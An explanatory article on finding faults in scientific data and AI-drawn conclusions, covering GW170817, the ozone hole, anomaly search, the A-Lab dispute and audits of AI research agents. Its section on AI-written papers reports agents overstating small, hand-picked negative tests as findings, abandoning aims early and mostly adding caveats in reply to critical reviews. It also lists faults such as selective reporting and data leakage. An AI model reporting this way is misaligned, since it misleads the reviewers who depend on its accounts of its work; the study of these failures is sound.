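On 17 August 2017, gravitational-wave detectors recorded two neutron stars spiralling together and merging, an event now called GW170817. Gravitational waves slightly change the distances between a detector's mirrors. The LIGO observatory has two detectors in the United States, at Hanford and Livingston, and the Virgo detector is in Italy. Software compares each detector's data with thousands of predicted signals and looks for matches in more than one detector at nearly the same time.

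This requirement normally works well, because bursts of noise, known as glitches, rarely hit two distant detectors at the same time. But about 1.1 seconds before the merger, a glitch lasting less than five milliseconds overloaded part of the system that controls the mirrors at Livingston. This prevented the search from registering the signal there, even though it was stronger at Livingston than at Hanford, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 26.4 compared with 18.8. Virgo's data could not make up for the loss, because they arrived late and contained only a very weak signal.

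| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:41:03 | The glitch disturbs the Livingston data |
| 12:41:04 | The stars merge |
| 12:41:06 | The Fermi satellite detects a burst of gamma rays |
| about 12:47 | The search registers a candidate at Hanford only |
| 13:08 | LIGO and Virgo send astronomers a first notice |
| 13:21 | They report a highly significant detection |
| about 17:55 | They send a precise map of the source's position |
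| about 23:30 | A telescope team finds the source in visible light |

People examined the data after the Hanford candidate appeared and before the first notice went out. Plots of frequency against time showed a long, clear track of rising frequency at both LIGO sites (Abbott, 2017, *GW170817*). The track lasted about 100 seconds, so people could still see nearly all of it despite a glitch of a few milliseconds. The gamma-ray burst was independent evidence that something had happened at that moment. LIGO had never before sent a rapid alert based on a single detector, according to *Multi-messenger Observations of a Binary Neutron Star Merger* (2017).

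That alert gave astronomers a time but no useful location, because the map from Hanford alone covered more than half the sky. *Improving the Detection of Gravitational-Wave Signals in Real Time* (2025) attributes the 5-hour-14-minute wait for a useful map to the need to remove the glitch first. Adding data from Livingston and Virgo narrowed the area to 31 square degrees.

### Removing the glitch without changing the signal

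For the urgent map, analysts set about 0.2 seconds of Livingston data around the glitch to zero. This is quick but also removes part of the signal. For the later measurements of the stars' masses and other properties, they modelled the glitch and subtracted it.

*Mitigation of the instrumental noise transient in gravitational-wave data surrounding GW170817* (Pankow, Chatziioannou and colleagues, 2018) explains how the software separates gravitational waves from glitches. The software models the data as a sum of short waves, each described by five numbers. A real gravitational wave reaches every detector, so one set of short waves can describe it in all of them, with four extra numbers for its direction and orientation. A glitch needs a separate set for each detector. With ten short waves and two detectors, the signal description uses 5 × 10 + 4 = 54 numbers and the glitch description uses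 5 × 10 × 2 = 100. If both fit equally well, the software favours the shorter signal description and treats that part of the data as signal.

A repair like this could distort the result, so Pankow and colleagues tested it. They added simulated signals with known properties to real data containing similar glitches, removed the glitches and measured the signals. The measurements remained unbiased, even with glitches louder than the original. Any laboratory that edits its raw data can run a similar test, and it should also keep the unedited version.

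Pankow and colleagues say that automated monitors, as well as manual checks, revealed the glitch and showed that the GW170817 signal was present in both detectors, so the popular lesson that people saw what the software missed is only roughly right. With the glitch removed, two later searches ranked GW170817 as by far the most significant event in almost six days of data. Software would therefore very probably have found the merger eventually. The experts mainly sped up the discovery, which mattered because the visible light from such a merger fades within hours or days.

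The problem was also easy to foresee, because similar glitches occur every few hours at each LIGO site. If they occur every three hours on average, a 100-second signal has about a 1% chance of overlapping with one at a given detector. Software can now do more of the work of locating glitches. *Chirp mass based glitch identification in long duration gravitational wave transients* (2020) describes an algorithm that located the GW170817 glitch to within 0.01 seconds.

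### How often did the expert checks help?

A single famous case cannot show how well people check data in general. Abbott, Abbott and colleagues (2019), in *Low-Latency Gravitational Wave Alerts for Multi-Messenger Astronomy*, provide better evidence by describing every alert from the nine-month observing run that included GW170817. Before each alert, people had to approve the candidate:

1. Operators at the detectors checked for unusual events, such as a thunderstorm or a truck near the building, within a minute.
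2. Specialists in the instruments and data met by phone and looked at plots from other sensors, which might reveal a source of noise.
3. Specialists in the search software checked whether weaker candidates were significant.
4. The scientists on duty chose a sky map and sent it to astronomers.

People rejected about half of the candidates because of glitches. They approved 14, of which later analysis confirmed six as real.

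Experts were essential to the prompt reporting of three of the six events. One was GW170817. The second occurred while the calibration was not in its normal state, and the third occurred during routine maintenance at Hanford. Abbott and colleagues credit the recovery of the last two to "expert vigilance rather than automated procedures". Alerts for those two were slow, going out about 6.5 and 13.5 hours after the events.

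The other eight alerts were false alarms or too weak to confirm. This is not very surprising, because the project's threshold allowed up to one false candidate from noise every two months in each search. Five searches ran during the 117 days when both LIGO detectors were working, so noise alone could have produced up to about ten such candidates. The experts could reject a candidate with visible signs of a glitch, but they had no obvious way to tell a weak signal from ordinary random noise.

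Approval also took time. Even when the software registered a candidate within a minute, astronomers typically received the notice 22 to 49 minutes after the event. Software upgrades to avoid glitches meant that people had to reject 80% fewer candidates in the second half of the run than in the first.

### Did NASA throw away the ozone hole?

In May 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica, based on ground measurements. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* says that one of Jonathan Shanklin's first tasks at the Survey was to check and correct all the data from its Antarctic ozone instrument.

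NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone over the same region, so people wondered why NASA had not reported the loss first. The Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85* gives a popular answer, which is that NASA had programmed its computer to ignore readings outside the expected range and that its scientists found the low values only when they went back through the full record.

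According to the scientists who processed the data, however, their software flagged suspicious readings but did not delete them. RealClimate (2017), a website run by climate scientists, says that the flag applied to readings below 180 Dobson units, a measure of the total ozone overhead. No reading before 1983 had been below 200. In August 1984, when the team began processing the data for October 1983, it noticed a large increase in flagged readings and investigated.

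The team first suspected a faulty sensor. The obvious test was to compare the satellite's readings with ground measurements, but the only Antarctic ozone data publicly available in real time came from the South Pole. The British data were not public. In an interview republished by SpaceDaily, NASA's Pawan Bhartia said that the team was highly confident by December 1984 that the hole was real. The team presented its results in August 1985, three months after the British paper appeared. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, by Bhartia and McPeters, credits the British paper with first bringing the hole to other scientists' attention.

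NASA's version is more detailed and comes from people who did the work, but they also had a reputation to defend. They trace the popular story to a colleague's answer in a television interview and say he was not involved in processing the ozone data at the time. In both versions, the low readings remained on file. The versions differ on whether anyone had studied those readings before May 1985, and a dated document from before then would be better evidence than anyone's memory.

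Even if NASA's account is completely right, its automatic check only marked the readings as suspicious and did not identify the ozone hole. People noticed that far too many readings had been marked, but only about ten months after the satellite took them, because nobody had processed the data sooner.

### Discoveries by volunteers

Sometimes non-specialists notice something odd. Galaxy Zoo asks volunteers to classify galaxies by shape from telescope images. In 2007, a Dutch schoolteacher, Hanny van Arkel, asked about a blue smudge near one of the galaxies. Astronomers later concluded that it was a huge cloud of gas, still glowing because of radiation from a galaxy whose centre had since faded. It became known as Hanny's Voorwerp, from the Dutch word for "object".

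Other Galaxy Zoo volunteers collected examples of small, round, green objects, which they called "peas". These turned out to be compact galaxies forming stars unusually fast. In both cases, volunteers noticed the objects, and astronomers needed further measurements to explain them.

Gravity Spy asks volunteers to sort pictures of LIGO glitches, with the help of a machine-learning classifier. A classifier trained on fixed categories has to put every glitch into one of them, even if none fits. Volunteers noticed groups of similar glitches that fit no existing category, and proposed new categories such as "paired doves" and "helix". The new categories help detector specialists look for a common cause, although naming a type of noise does not remove it.

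These volunteers could report things outside their assigned task. Without Galaxy Zoo's discussion forum, van Arkel could only have classified the galaxy and moved on. The microscope laboratory could add a "something else" button and a comment box to its labelling screen, though someone would have to read the comments.

### Setting up checks that involve an expert

The laboratory can arrange for odd images to reach its expert in a few simple ways:

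- The expert opens a small random sample of raw images each week, including some that the software rejected. Processed images may already have lost the evidence of a fault.
- Software sends an image to the expert if it is unlike the training data, even if the classifier is confident.
- Software reports how many images it flagged in each batch, and the expert investigates any sharp change.
- Automatic rules mark suspicious data but never delete them.

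Most alarms will be false if faults are rare. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 images have an unusual fault, and a check catches 90% of faulty images but also flags 1% of the others. The expert receives 9 faulty images and about 100 without faults, so only 8% of the alarms are real. At one minute per image, reviewing these takes less than two hours, compared with 167 hours for all 10,000.

The total number of flags may be more informative than any single flag. If a typical batch of 10,000 images produces about 109 flags, chance alone will move the total up or down by roughly 10. A batch with 200 flags therefore needs an explanation, even if each flagged image looks like an ordinary error. The NASA team says it noticed the missing ozone this way.

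Checking a result against another source works best when the two sources do not share a weakness. A second microscope of the same model may have the same optical fault, and a second classifier trained on the same images may make the same mistake. The Fermi satellite's gamma-ray detection was valuable because a glitch at a detector in Louisiana could not have affected it.

### Active anomaly search

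An anomaly detector ranks cases by how unusual they are, without needing examples of what to find. One common method, an isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random values. A case that ends up alone after only a few splits is unusual.

Unusual cases are often boring. The top of the list may be full of dust specks and damaged files, so an expert could spend hours on it without finding anything useful. Active anomaly search reduces this problem by learning from the expert's ratings. Astronomaly, which the astronomers Michelle Lochner and Bruce Bassett introduced in 2021, works roughly like this:

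1. The software describes each image with a set of numerical features.
2. An anomaly detector ranks the images by how unusual those features are.
3. The expert rates some of the highest-ranked images for interest.
4. A second model learns to predict the ratings.
5. The software combines predicted interest with the original ranking and shows the expert new images.

A simplified formula for the new score is

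score = w × predicted interest + (1 − w) × unusualness,

where w is close to 1 if the expert has rated similar images and close to 0 if not. For three of the microscope images, this might give:

| Image | Unusualness | Predicted interest | w | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust speck | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.26 |
| Branching crack | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| Unfamiliar pattern | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.77 |

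The dust speck falls from first place to last, while the unfamiliar pattern stays near the top because the software has little evidence about whether the expert would find it interesting. Without w, the search would soon show only more examples of what the expert already liked.

In a test with Galaxy Zoo images, Lochner and Bassett found that learning from ratings roughly doubled the number of interesting objects among the first 100 shown. But the test used people's existing classifications to decide what counted as interesting, so it measured how well the software finds objects that someone has already recognised as unusual.

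AnomalyMatch, a tool developed at the European Space Agency, starts with a few labelled examples and many unlabelled images, and an expert corrects its choices between rounds of training. Its developers used it to search nearly 100 million small images from the Hubble Space Telescope's archive in two to three days. They found more than 1,300 unusual objects, over 800 of them new to the scientific literature.

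Most of these objects were of known types, particularly merging or interacting galaxies, but a few dozen fitted no obvious category. The search found about one unusual object per 75,000 images, far too few to locate by random inspection. How many it missed is unknown, because nobody has examined the whole archive.

Anomaly-search software that learns from an expert's ratings can hide faults. An expert looking for new materials may rate every image with a blurred corner as uninteresting, and the software will learn to hide them. If the blur comes from a lens that is slowly working loose, the software will be hiding evidence of the fault. It is better to record "probably a fault" separately from "not interesting" and to count how often the expert uses each.

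### Monitoring a particle detector

Large particle detectors have so many parts that some are always malfunctioning. At CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, people on shift watch plots of the incoming data and compare them with plots from normal operation. A dead group of sensors may appear as a hole in a map of detector activity, and a noisy group as a bright spot. Specialists review the data again later and decide which periods are good enough to use for physics analysis.

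The people on shift can have a fault repaired before it spoils more data, while the later review can use slower checks and corrected calibrations. If the specialists understand a fault, they may be able to exclude data from the affected part of the detector and keep the rest.

Fixed alarm limits work well for a sensor that fails completely. They are less suited to one that loses a few percent of its signal, because normal readings also change with the rate of collisions. An autoencoder is a neural network that can help with this. It learns to compress and reconstruct maps from normal operation, and a large reconstruction error suggests a fault:

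error = Σ (measured activity − reconstructed activity)².

The sum covers all parts of the map, but physicists can also plot the error for each part separately so that a specialist can see where to look.

CMS, one of the large experiments at CERN, tried an autoencoder on the part of its detector that measures the energy of electrons and photons. In 2023, its physicists reported that the autoencoder had caught problems that the existing monitoring system missed. People still had to diagnose the problem and decide what to do, since a harmless change in how the accelerator is running may also cause a large reconstruction error.

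### Repairing a robot from a distance

A fault that a person could fix in seconds, such as a fallen vial, can stop a self-driving laboratory. Ochiai, Tahara-Arai and colleagues (2025), in *Automating care by self-maintainability for full laboratory automation*, list other jobs that automated laboratories still leave to people, including refilling supplies and dealing with bubbles and pipetting errors. They regard this work as a bottleneck and want laboratories to detect and handle such problems themselves. Their proposal is a design without test results, but it keeps people involved in some decisions. If a robot drops one of several sample plates, for example, the system might ask the scientist whether to continue with the rest.

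Until laboratories can do this, a person could fix some faults by controlling the robot remotely, which would also avoid exposing them to hazardous materials. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, tested the idea at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States. An operator watched video from a camera on a robot arm and moved the arm with a 3D mouse, a knob that can be pushed and twisted in any direction.

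Six people with little experience of remote control made 86 attempts to fix three staged faults. They had to finish moving a vial after the robot stopped halfway, replace a missing vial holder, or pick up a fallen vial. An attempt failed if the arm hit something, pushed too hard, overreached or left its permitted area.

| Control method | Successful repairs |
|---|---|
| The knob controls every movement | 70.5% |
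| Separate keys control two of the rotations | 80.4% |

Separating the controls also made successful repairs about 26 seconds faster on average. This difference is more convincing than the difference in success rate, because chance could easily produce a gap of ten percentage points with roughly 43 attempts per method.

In a second test, eight people moved the arm around obstacles to line up two markers. Fewer than half succeeded in their first two attempts, but all succeeded on the sixth. Watching a demonstration of a suitable path may have helped further, as average times fell from 77 seconds to about 40. But everyone saw the demonstrations after six attempts without them, so practice may account for much of the improvement.

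A failure rate of 20% to 30% is too high for a laboratory with expensive glassware, so operators should practise before a real fault occurs. Wu and colleagues also demonstrated the arm cleaning up a simulated chemical spill, but did not measure its success rate. None of the tests required anyone to notice a fault. In practice, an operator can repair only the faults that a sensor or a person has found, and a robot that dispenses too little liquid may never trigger an alarm.

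### When machines catch what people miss

The gravitational-wave project also gives evidence against relying on people. Slower automatic searches found two more mergers, GW170729 and GW170818, that neither the rapid searches nor the experts had reported at the time. The slower searches could use cleaned data and more information about the background noise.

Later analysis also corrected decisions that people had approved. In January 2017, experts looked at one candidate before the project sent an alert 67 minutes after the event. The project later retracted the alert after finding that the supposed signal was related to seismic noise. The experts had much less time and information than the later analysts, so this case does not show that software is generally better at spotting noise.

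Software has clear advantages when the evidence is spread over many sensors or a long period. An expert looking at one microscope image cannot see that the average brightness has fallen by 0.1% every day for a month, but a trend line would show it. Software also applies the same test to every image, whereas a person's attention may lapse. People are more useful when the right test is unclear or the evidence comes from outside the data, such as a truck passing the building.

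### Faults that nobody finds

Stories about a person catching a machine's mistake, or the reverse, cannot show how often either succeeds, because a fault that both miss usually produces no story. GW170817 was especially favourable because it was the loudest gravitational-wave signal detected up to then and a satellite recorded gamma rays from the same event. A fainter merger with the same glitch and no gamma rays might have gone unreported.

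A laboratory can roughly estimate how many faulty images it has missed by having the software and the expert check the same images separately. Suppose the software finds 40 faulty images and the expert finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The expert found half of the faulty images that the software found, which suggests that the expert finds about half of all faulty images. If the expert's 30 are half of the total, the total is about 60. The two checks together found 50, so about ten faulty images remain undetected.

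This calculation assumes that a fault missed by one check is no more likely to be missed by the other. This is often false because faint faults are hard for both to detect. The calculation then overestimates how well each check works and underestimates the number of missed faults. The estimate is also unusable if the expert sees the software's flags before checking the data.

Another option is to plant faults and count how many the checks find. LIGO does something similar by moving a detector's mirrors to imitate a gravitational wave. If the microscope laboratory planted 20 faulty images and its checks found 15, the detection rate would be 75%, with a 95% range of 53% to 89%. But people can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of, so the result is weak evidence of how well the checks find other kinds. It helps to have someone from outside the project choose the faults, preferably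 someone who has seen different equipment fail.

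## Checking the conclusions an AI system draws from experiments

An experiment can run without a fault and still lead to a wrong conclusion. Even if the robots weigh the right powders and the instrument measures the product accurately, the software that interprets the measurement can misidentify the product. More data from the same instrument may only repeat the mistake, so someone has to consider what else could have produced the result.

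### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that in 17 days the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted.

The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures. The researchers chose entries that were predicted to be stable or very nearly stable and that the database marked as "theoretical", meaning they are not in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a large catalogue of known crystals. Software trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make each target. Robots then mixed the ingredients, heated them, ground up the product and measured it with X-rays. If the target made up no more than half of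 the product, an algorithm proposed another recipe.

### Identifying a compound from X-rays

A crystalline powder reflects X-rays strongly only at certain angles, which appear as peaks on a graph. A peak occurs where

nλ = 2d sin θ.

Here λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, d is the distance between layers of atoms, θ is the angle between the beam and the layers, and n is a whole number. The positions of the peaks give the distances between layers, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. A mixture's pattern contains the peaks of all its ingredients, which makes the pattern harder to interpret.

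The A-Lab's software identified each product in four steps:

1. It collected known structures containing the target's elements from the ICSD and added the target's calculated structure.
2. It simulated 200 patterns for each structure, with distortions such as impurity peaks, and trained a neural network to tell the structures apart.
3. It showed the measured pattern to 100 versions of the network, each with half of its connections switched off at random. The structure with the most votes won, and its share of the votes was the stated confidence.
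4. A second program checked the answer by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the powder until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. This also shows how much of each compound the powder contains.

When the software's fit was poor, the researchers analysed the pattern by hand. If they suspected that some atoms had swapped places, they fitted a version of the target in which those atoms were mixed.

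### The objections

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the 41 compounds and two more that the researchers had obtained by regrinding and reheating samples themselves. They concluded that none of the 43 was new. In seven, the target made up less than half of the product. Leeman and colleagues counted four kinds of error in the other 36:

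| Error | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| Very poor fit, often missing strong peaks | 18 |
| Fitted structure differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence that the atoms are ordered as predicted | 24 |
| Compound already in the ICSD | 3 |

Many compounds had more than one error, and only one had none.

The most common error concerns whether a crystal is ordered or disordered. Each element in an ordered crystal has its own positions, while in a disordered crystal two elements share the same positions at random, as sodium and potassium can in a mixed salt. The Materials Project lists only ordered structures, because the standard calculations cannot assign a fraction of an atom to a position. It can therefore label the ordered version of a material "theoretical" even though chemists have known the disordered version for decades.

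One of the 43, Mg₃NiO₄, shows how a crystallographer can tell the two apart. If magnesium and nickel had separate positions, as predicted, there would be a peak near 21.1°, but the measured pattern has none. Leeman and colleagues also looked at the size of the crystal's repeating unit. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and the size of the unit changes almost in a straight line with the share of nickel, x:

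size = (1 − x) × 4.214 + x × 4.172 ångströms.

With one nickel atom for every three magnesium atoms, x is 0.25 and the size is 4.203 ångströms, the same as in the A-Lab's structure file. So the powder was very probably an ordinary mixed oxide.

X-rays sometimes cannot distinguish a new ordered compound from a known disordered one. Five of the products were lead–antimony oxides containing a third metal, and chemists had reported disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. The ordered and disordered structures of the tin compound have almost identical X-ray patterns because tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally. Leeman and colleagues could explain the measured pattern with the known disordered compound and some tin oxide. They argue that nobody should conclude that a new material has formed when known ones explain the data.

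Their own analysis relies on measurements reconstructed from published graphs, which they admit is not ideal, and they do not claim that their fits are definitive. They also accept that the ordered compounds might form by another route.

### The reply and the correction

The argument was partly about the A-Lab's purpose. A Chemistry World news report (2024) quotes Robert Palgrave, one of the critics, calling the automated refinement "completely novice human level". Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, had replied that a person could certainly do a better refinement, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. He also published more data to support the original results.

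In 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published an *Author Correction* that revised the claims. They had checked the diffraction patterns by hand to see whether any known compound could explain the peaks as well as the target did. Outside reviewers assessed this work.

| Stage | Targets | Reported successes |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 58 | 41 |
| Without a compound that was in the training data by mistake | 57 | 40 |
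| Without four compounds that X-rays could not confirm | 57 | 36 |

These 36 differ from the 36 in Leeman and colleagues' count, which included the two compounds made with human help and left out the seven partial successes.

The correction also changed the meaning of "new". The researchers say that readers misinterpreted the claim, which meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The misreading was natural because the original abstract by Szymanski and colleagues simply described "41 novel compounds". The corrected paper adds that other researchers had already reported many of the target compositions or closely related ones.

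Both sides can now claim some support because they define success differently. Szymanski and colleagues count a disordered version of a target as a success if it has the same overall composition and basic crystal structure. Leeman and colleagues consider the disordered version a different material, and often one that was already known. The looser standard is reasonable for testing whether robots can carry out a synthesis, and by that standard the A-Lab succeeded with 63% of its targets. That standard is too loose for a claim of discovery, because often only the ordering of its atoms distinguished a target from a known material.

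### Which errors could the software have noticed?

A good uncertainty estimate would have exposed some of the A-Lab's errors but not others:

| Error | Would a stated uncertainty show it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Poor fit | Yes | Someone to explain the unmatched peaks |
| Disorder mistaken for order | Only if the software considers the disordered structure | Knowledge of the elements, and sometimes another measurement |
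| Known compound counted as new | No | A literature search |
| Target in the training data | No | A comparison of two lists |

Poor fits are the easiest errors to catch. The software could withhold a report of success if large differences remained after the Rietveld refinement or a strong peak had no match.

Disorder is harder to handle. If the disordered structure is not among the candidates, all 100 networks may choose the ordered one because it is the closest match available. The stated confidence would then be 100%, and the fit might be excellent.

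If both structures are candidates, Bayes' theorem gives

odds of order after measuring = odds before × p(pattern | ordered) / p(pattern | disordered).

Suppose that, based on the elements and the heating, a crystallographer thinks a disordered product is nine times as likely as an ordered one. The measured pattern is 1.2 times as probable if the product is ordered. The odds that it is ordered therefore rise from 1:9 to 1.2:9, a probability of only 12%. When two structures give nearly the same pattern, the answer depends almost entirely on what the expert knew beforehand.

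Software can supply part of this knowledge. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues tried to make 34 compounds that databases listed as stable or nearly so. They used a model that estimates the chance of disorder from the chemical formula alone. Only four of the 34 formed ordered structures that nobody had reported before, and each of these had a predicted chance of disorder of 20% or less. Another ten formed disordered versions of the target, including one with a predicted chance of 90%. But a low figure did not guarantee success, because several targets with a predicted chance close to zero broke up into mixtures of other compounds.

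Di Gianluca and colleagues also show how hard it is to establish that a compound is new. After choosing their targets, they searched the literature more thoroughly and found that three of their products were already known. One was in the ICSD even though the Materials Project labelled it "theoretical", the same label the A-Lab used to select its targets.

Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026) reports that the A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. At that speed, checking by hand can easily become the slowest part of the work.

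### Reports written by an AI system

Some systems carry out the whole analysis, from choosing a hypothesis to writing the report. Edison Scientific's Kosmos receives a dataset and a research objective and works for up to 12 hours. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that the system runs an average of 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers each time. Every statement in its reports cites a paper or a piece of analysis.

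To measure accuracy, the developers took 102 statements from three reports. Expert scientists tried to confirm each statement with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They confirmed 79.4% overall. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Type of statement | Statements | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
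| Finding from the literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |

The interpretations matter most, since they usually contain the scientific conclusion, and they were also the least reliable. Eight of the 19 interpretations were wrong, compared with 13 of the other 83 statements. With so few interpretations, the 95% range for their accuracy is wide, at about 36% to 77%, but an expert with little time should still check them first.

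Errors also accumulate when a conclusion depends on several statements. If a conclusion requires two data analyses, one literature finding and one interpretation to be right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.855² × 0.821 × 0.579, or about 35%.

One Kosmos run shows how a sound analysis can lead to a conclusion that goes too far. Kosmos analysed chemical measurements from the brains of cooled mice, which a human team had already analysed but not yet published. It reached the same main conclusion as the team, that cooling makes brain cells recycle the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and its figures matched theirs almost exactly. It then ruled out the possibility that the cells were also making more of these building blocks from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data could not settle this, because the measurements recorded amounts at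 one moment and not rates of production. A biochemist would know that answering this question required a different experiment.

The developers ran this study themselves, and it covered only three reports, which they described as representative. Hiding the original code was sensible because it made the experts work independently. However, a statement might have failed the test only because the expert made a different but equally reasonable analytic choice. The accuracy rate also doesn't show whether the true statements were important. The developers' academic partners did estimate that the findings from one run would have taken them about six months, but this is an impression rather than a measurement.

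### Faults that do not show in the finished paper

The experts who checked Kosmos could repeat its analyses because they had the data. Reviewers often have only the finished paper, which may leave out the most important facts. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* tested how much this matters for systems that carry out machine-learning research. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) looks at four faults:

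- The system tests its method on an unsuitable benchmark.
- Test data leak into training, so the results look too good.
- The system reports a measure of success that flatters the method.
- The system tries many versions and reports only the one with the best test result.

A language model tried to detect each fault, first from the paper alone and then from the paper, the logs and the code.

| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
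|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Flattering measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |

Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the paper alone was almost useless. One reason is that a paper can hide selective reporting. If a system tries 20 worthless methods and each has a 5% chance of looking successful, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A paper about that one method can be accurate throughout, and the other 19 would appear only in the logs.

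The checker still made many mistakes with full access. For data leakage, it raised a false alarm in 22% of the cases that had none. A human expert might do better in both conditions, but no expert can find evidence that the paper leaves out, so an expert can reasonably refuse to review an AI-written paper that comes without its logs and code.

### When the original authors mark the work

A few AI-written papers have passed peer review. Sakana, a Japanese company, entered three manuscripts for a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue that passing peer review is weak evidence of quality. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many papers and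 mention only the successes.

Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried a different test. They found two research teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS but not yet made them public, and gave each team's research question to an AI agent. The agent had six days, $3,000 of language-model credit, further computing credit, and access to the web, but it could not look up the answer because nobody had published it. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

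One paper was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data.

| | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

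Both were clear rejections. The agents had done all the programming and run the experiments without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the original authors. They rejected these ideas after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and presented the negative results as real findings. Tests on so little data can easily miss a real effect. The reviewers wrote that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

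The agents could have done more. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with over half of their language-model budget unused.

The researchers told the agents to get reviews from other AI tools as they worked, and these reviews covered many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. In dozens of rounds, the automatic reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text instead of designing the better experiment that was needed. Automatic criticism is therefore worth having in a laboratory, but a person should decide whether the AI system has responded to it adequately.

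Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and have released the reviews and some of the agents' work so that others can judge. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software gave similar results. Newer models may do better, and the researchers plan to test some of them.

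### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematicians can avoid some of this reading. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The program accepts or rejects the proof regardless of how confident the author was or whether the author was human.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many of them came with formal proofs in Lean. The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. If one expert needed a week to check each manuscript, checking all 722 would take about 14 years. The expert would not have to check the individual steps of results that have a formal proof.

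A mathematician still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the manuscript. For example, Lean will accept a proof that every number with certain properties is prime even if no number has those properties, which would make the theorem true but empty. The mathematician also has to check that the proof assumes no unusual axioms, and to judge whether the result is new or interesting, which Lean cannot do. If these checks took an hour per manuscript, 722 manuscripts would take about 18 working weeks.

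Experimental science has no equivalent of Lean, because no set of axioms determines what material an experiment produced. A program can confirm that an analysis gives the same numbers when rerun, or that the structure file matches the one in the paper. The second check would have caught eight of the errors on Leeman and colleagues' list. But a program cannot prove from the X-ray pattern alone that no other material would explain it.

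Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, suggests a practice that works for both fields, which is to state with each result the strongest claim that the evidence supports and a stronger one that it does not. An accepted proof supports the claim that the formal statement is true, but not that the statement describes anything in nature. The A-Lab's results support the claim that 36 powders contained the target or a disordered version of it, but not that 36 materials were new to science. Li's paper is conceptual and does not test whether writing claims this way reduces errors, but the practice takes very little effort and might have prevented much of the A-Lab dispute.

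### A checklist for conclusions

An expert can apply five checks to any conclusion that an AI system draws from an experiment.

1. Look at the raw data. Open the measurement behind the main conclusion, and not only the graph that the system drew from it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, stress the difference between the conditions that software ordered and those that actually occurred. A furnace set to 1,000 °C may have reached only 950 °C. The record should therefore include the actual temperature, the history of the sample and the calibration of the instrument. It should also list every analysis the system tried, including those it dropped.

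2. Write down other explanations. It is best to do this before reading the system's own interpretation. For a powder, they include unreacted ingredients, impurities and known compounds of the same elements. Suppose an AI system tells the microscope laboratory that a new furnace causes more defects. If most of the images from that furnace came from one microscope, the microscope could be the real cause. The expert should then ask for a comparison that separates the two, such as images of the same samples from both microscopes.

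3. Define "new" and search for it. The claim should say whether the result is new to the software, to a particular database or to science. Someone who knows the field should do the search, because old work may use different names. One of the A-Lab's targets was KMn₃O₆, which chemists might also write as K₀.₃₃MnO₂. A search for the first formula could miss papers that use the second.

4. Check for leakage from the training data. Compare the test cases with the training data, and look for near-duplicates as well as exact matches. If any turn up, remove them and recalculate the result. With a language model, it is often impossible to see the training data. The safest test is then a question whose answer nobody has published, as in Kirgis and colleagues' study.

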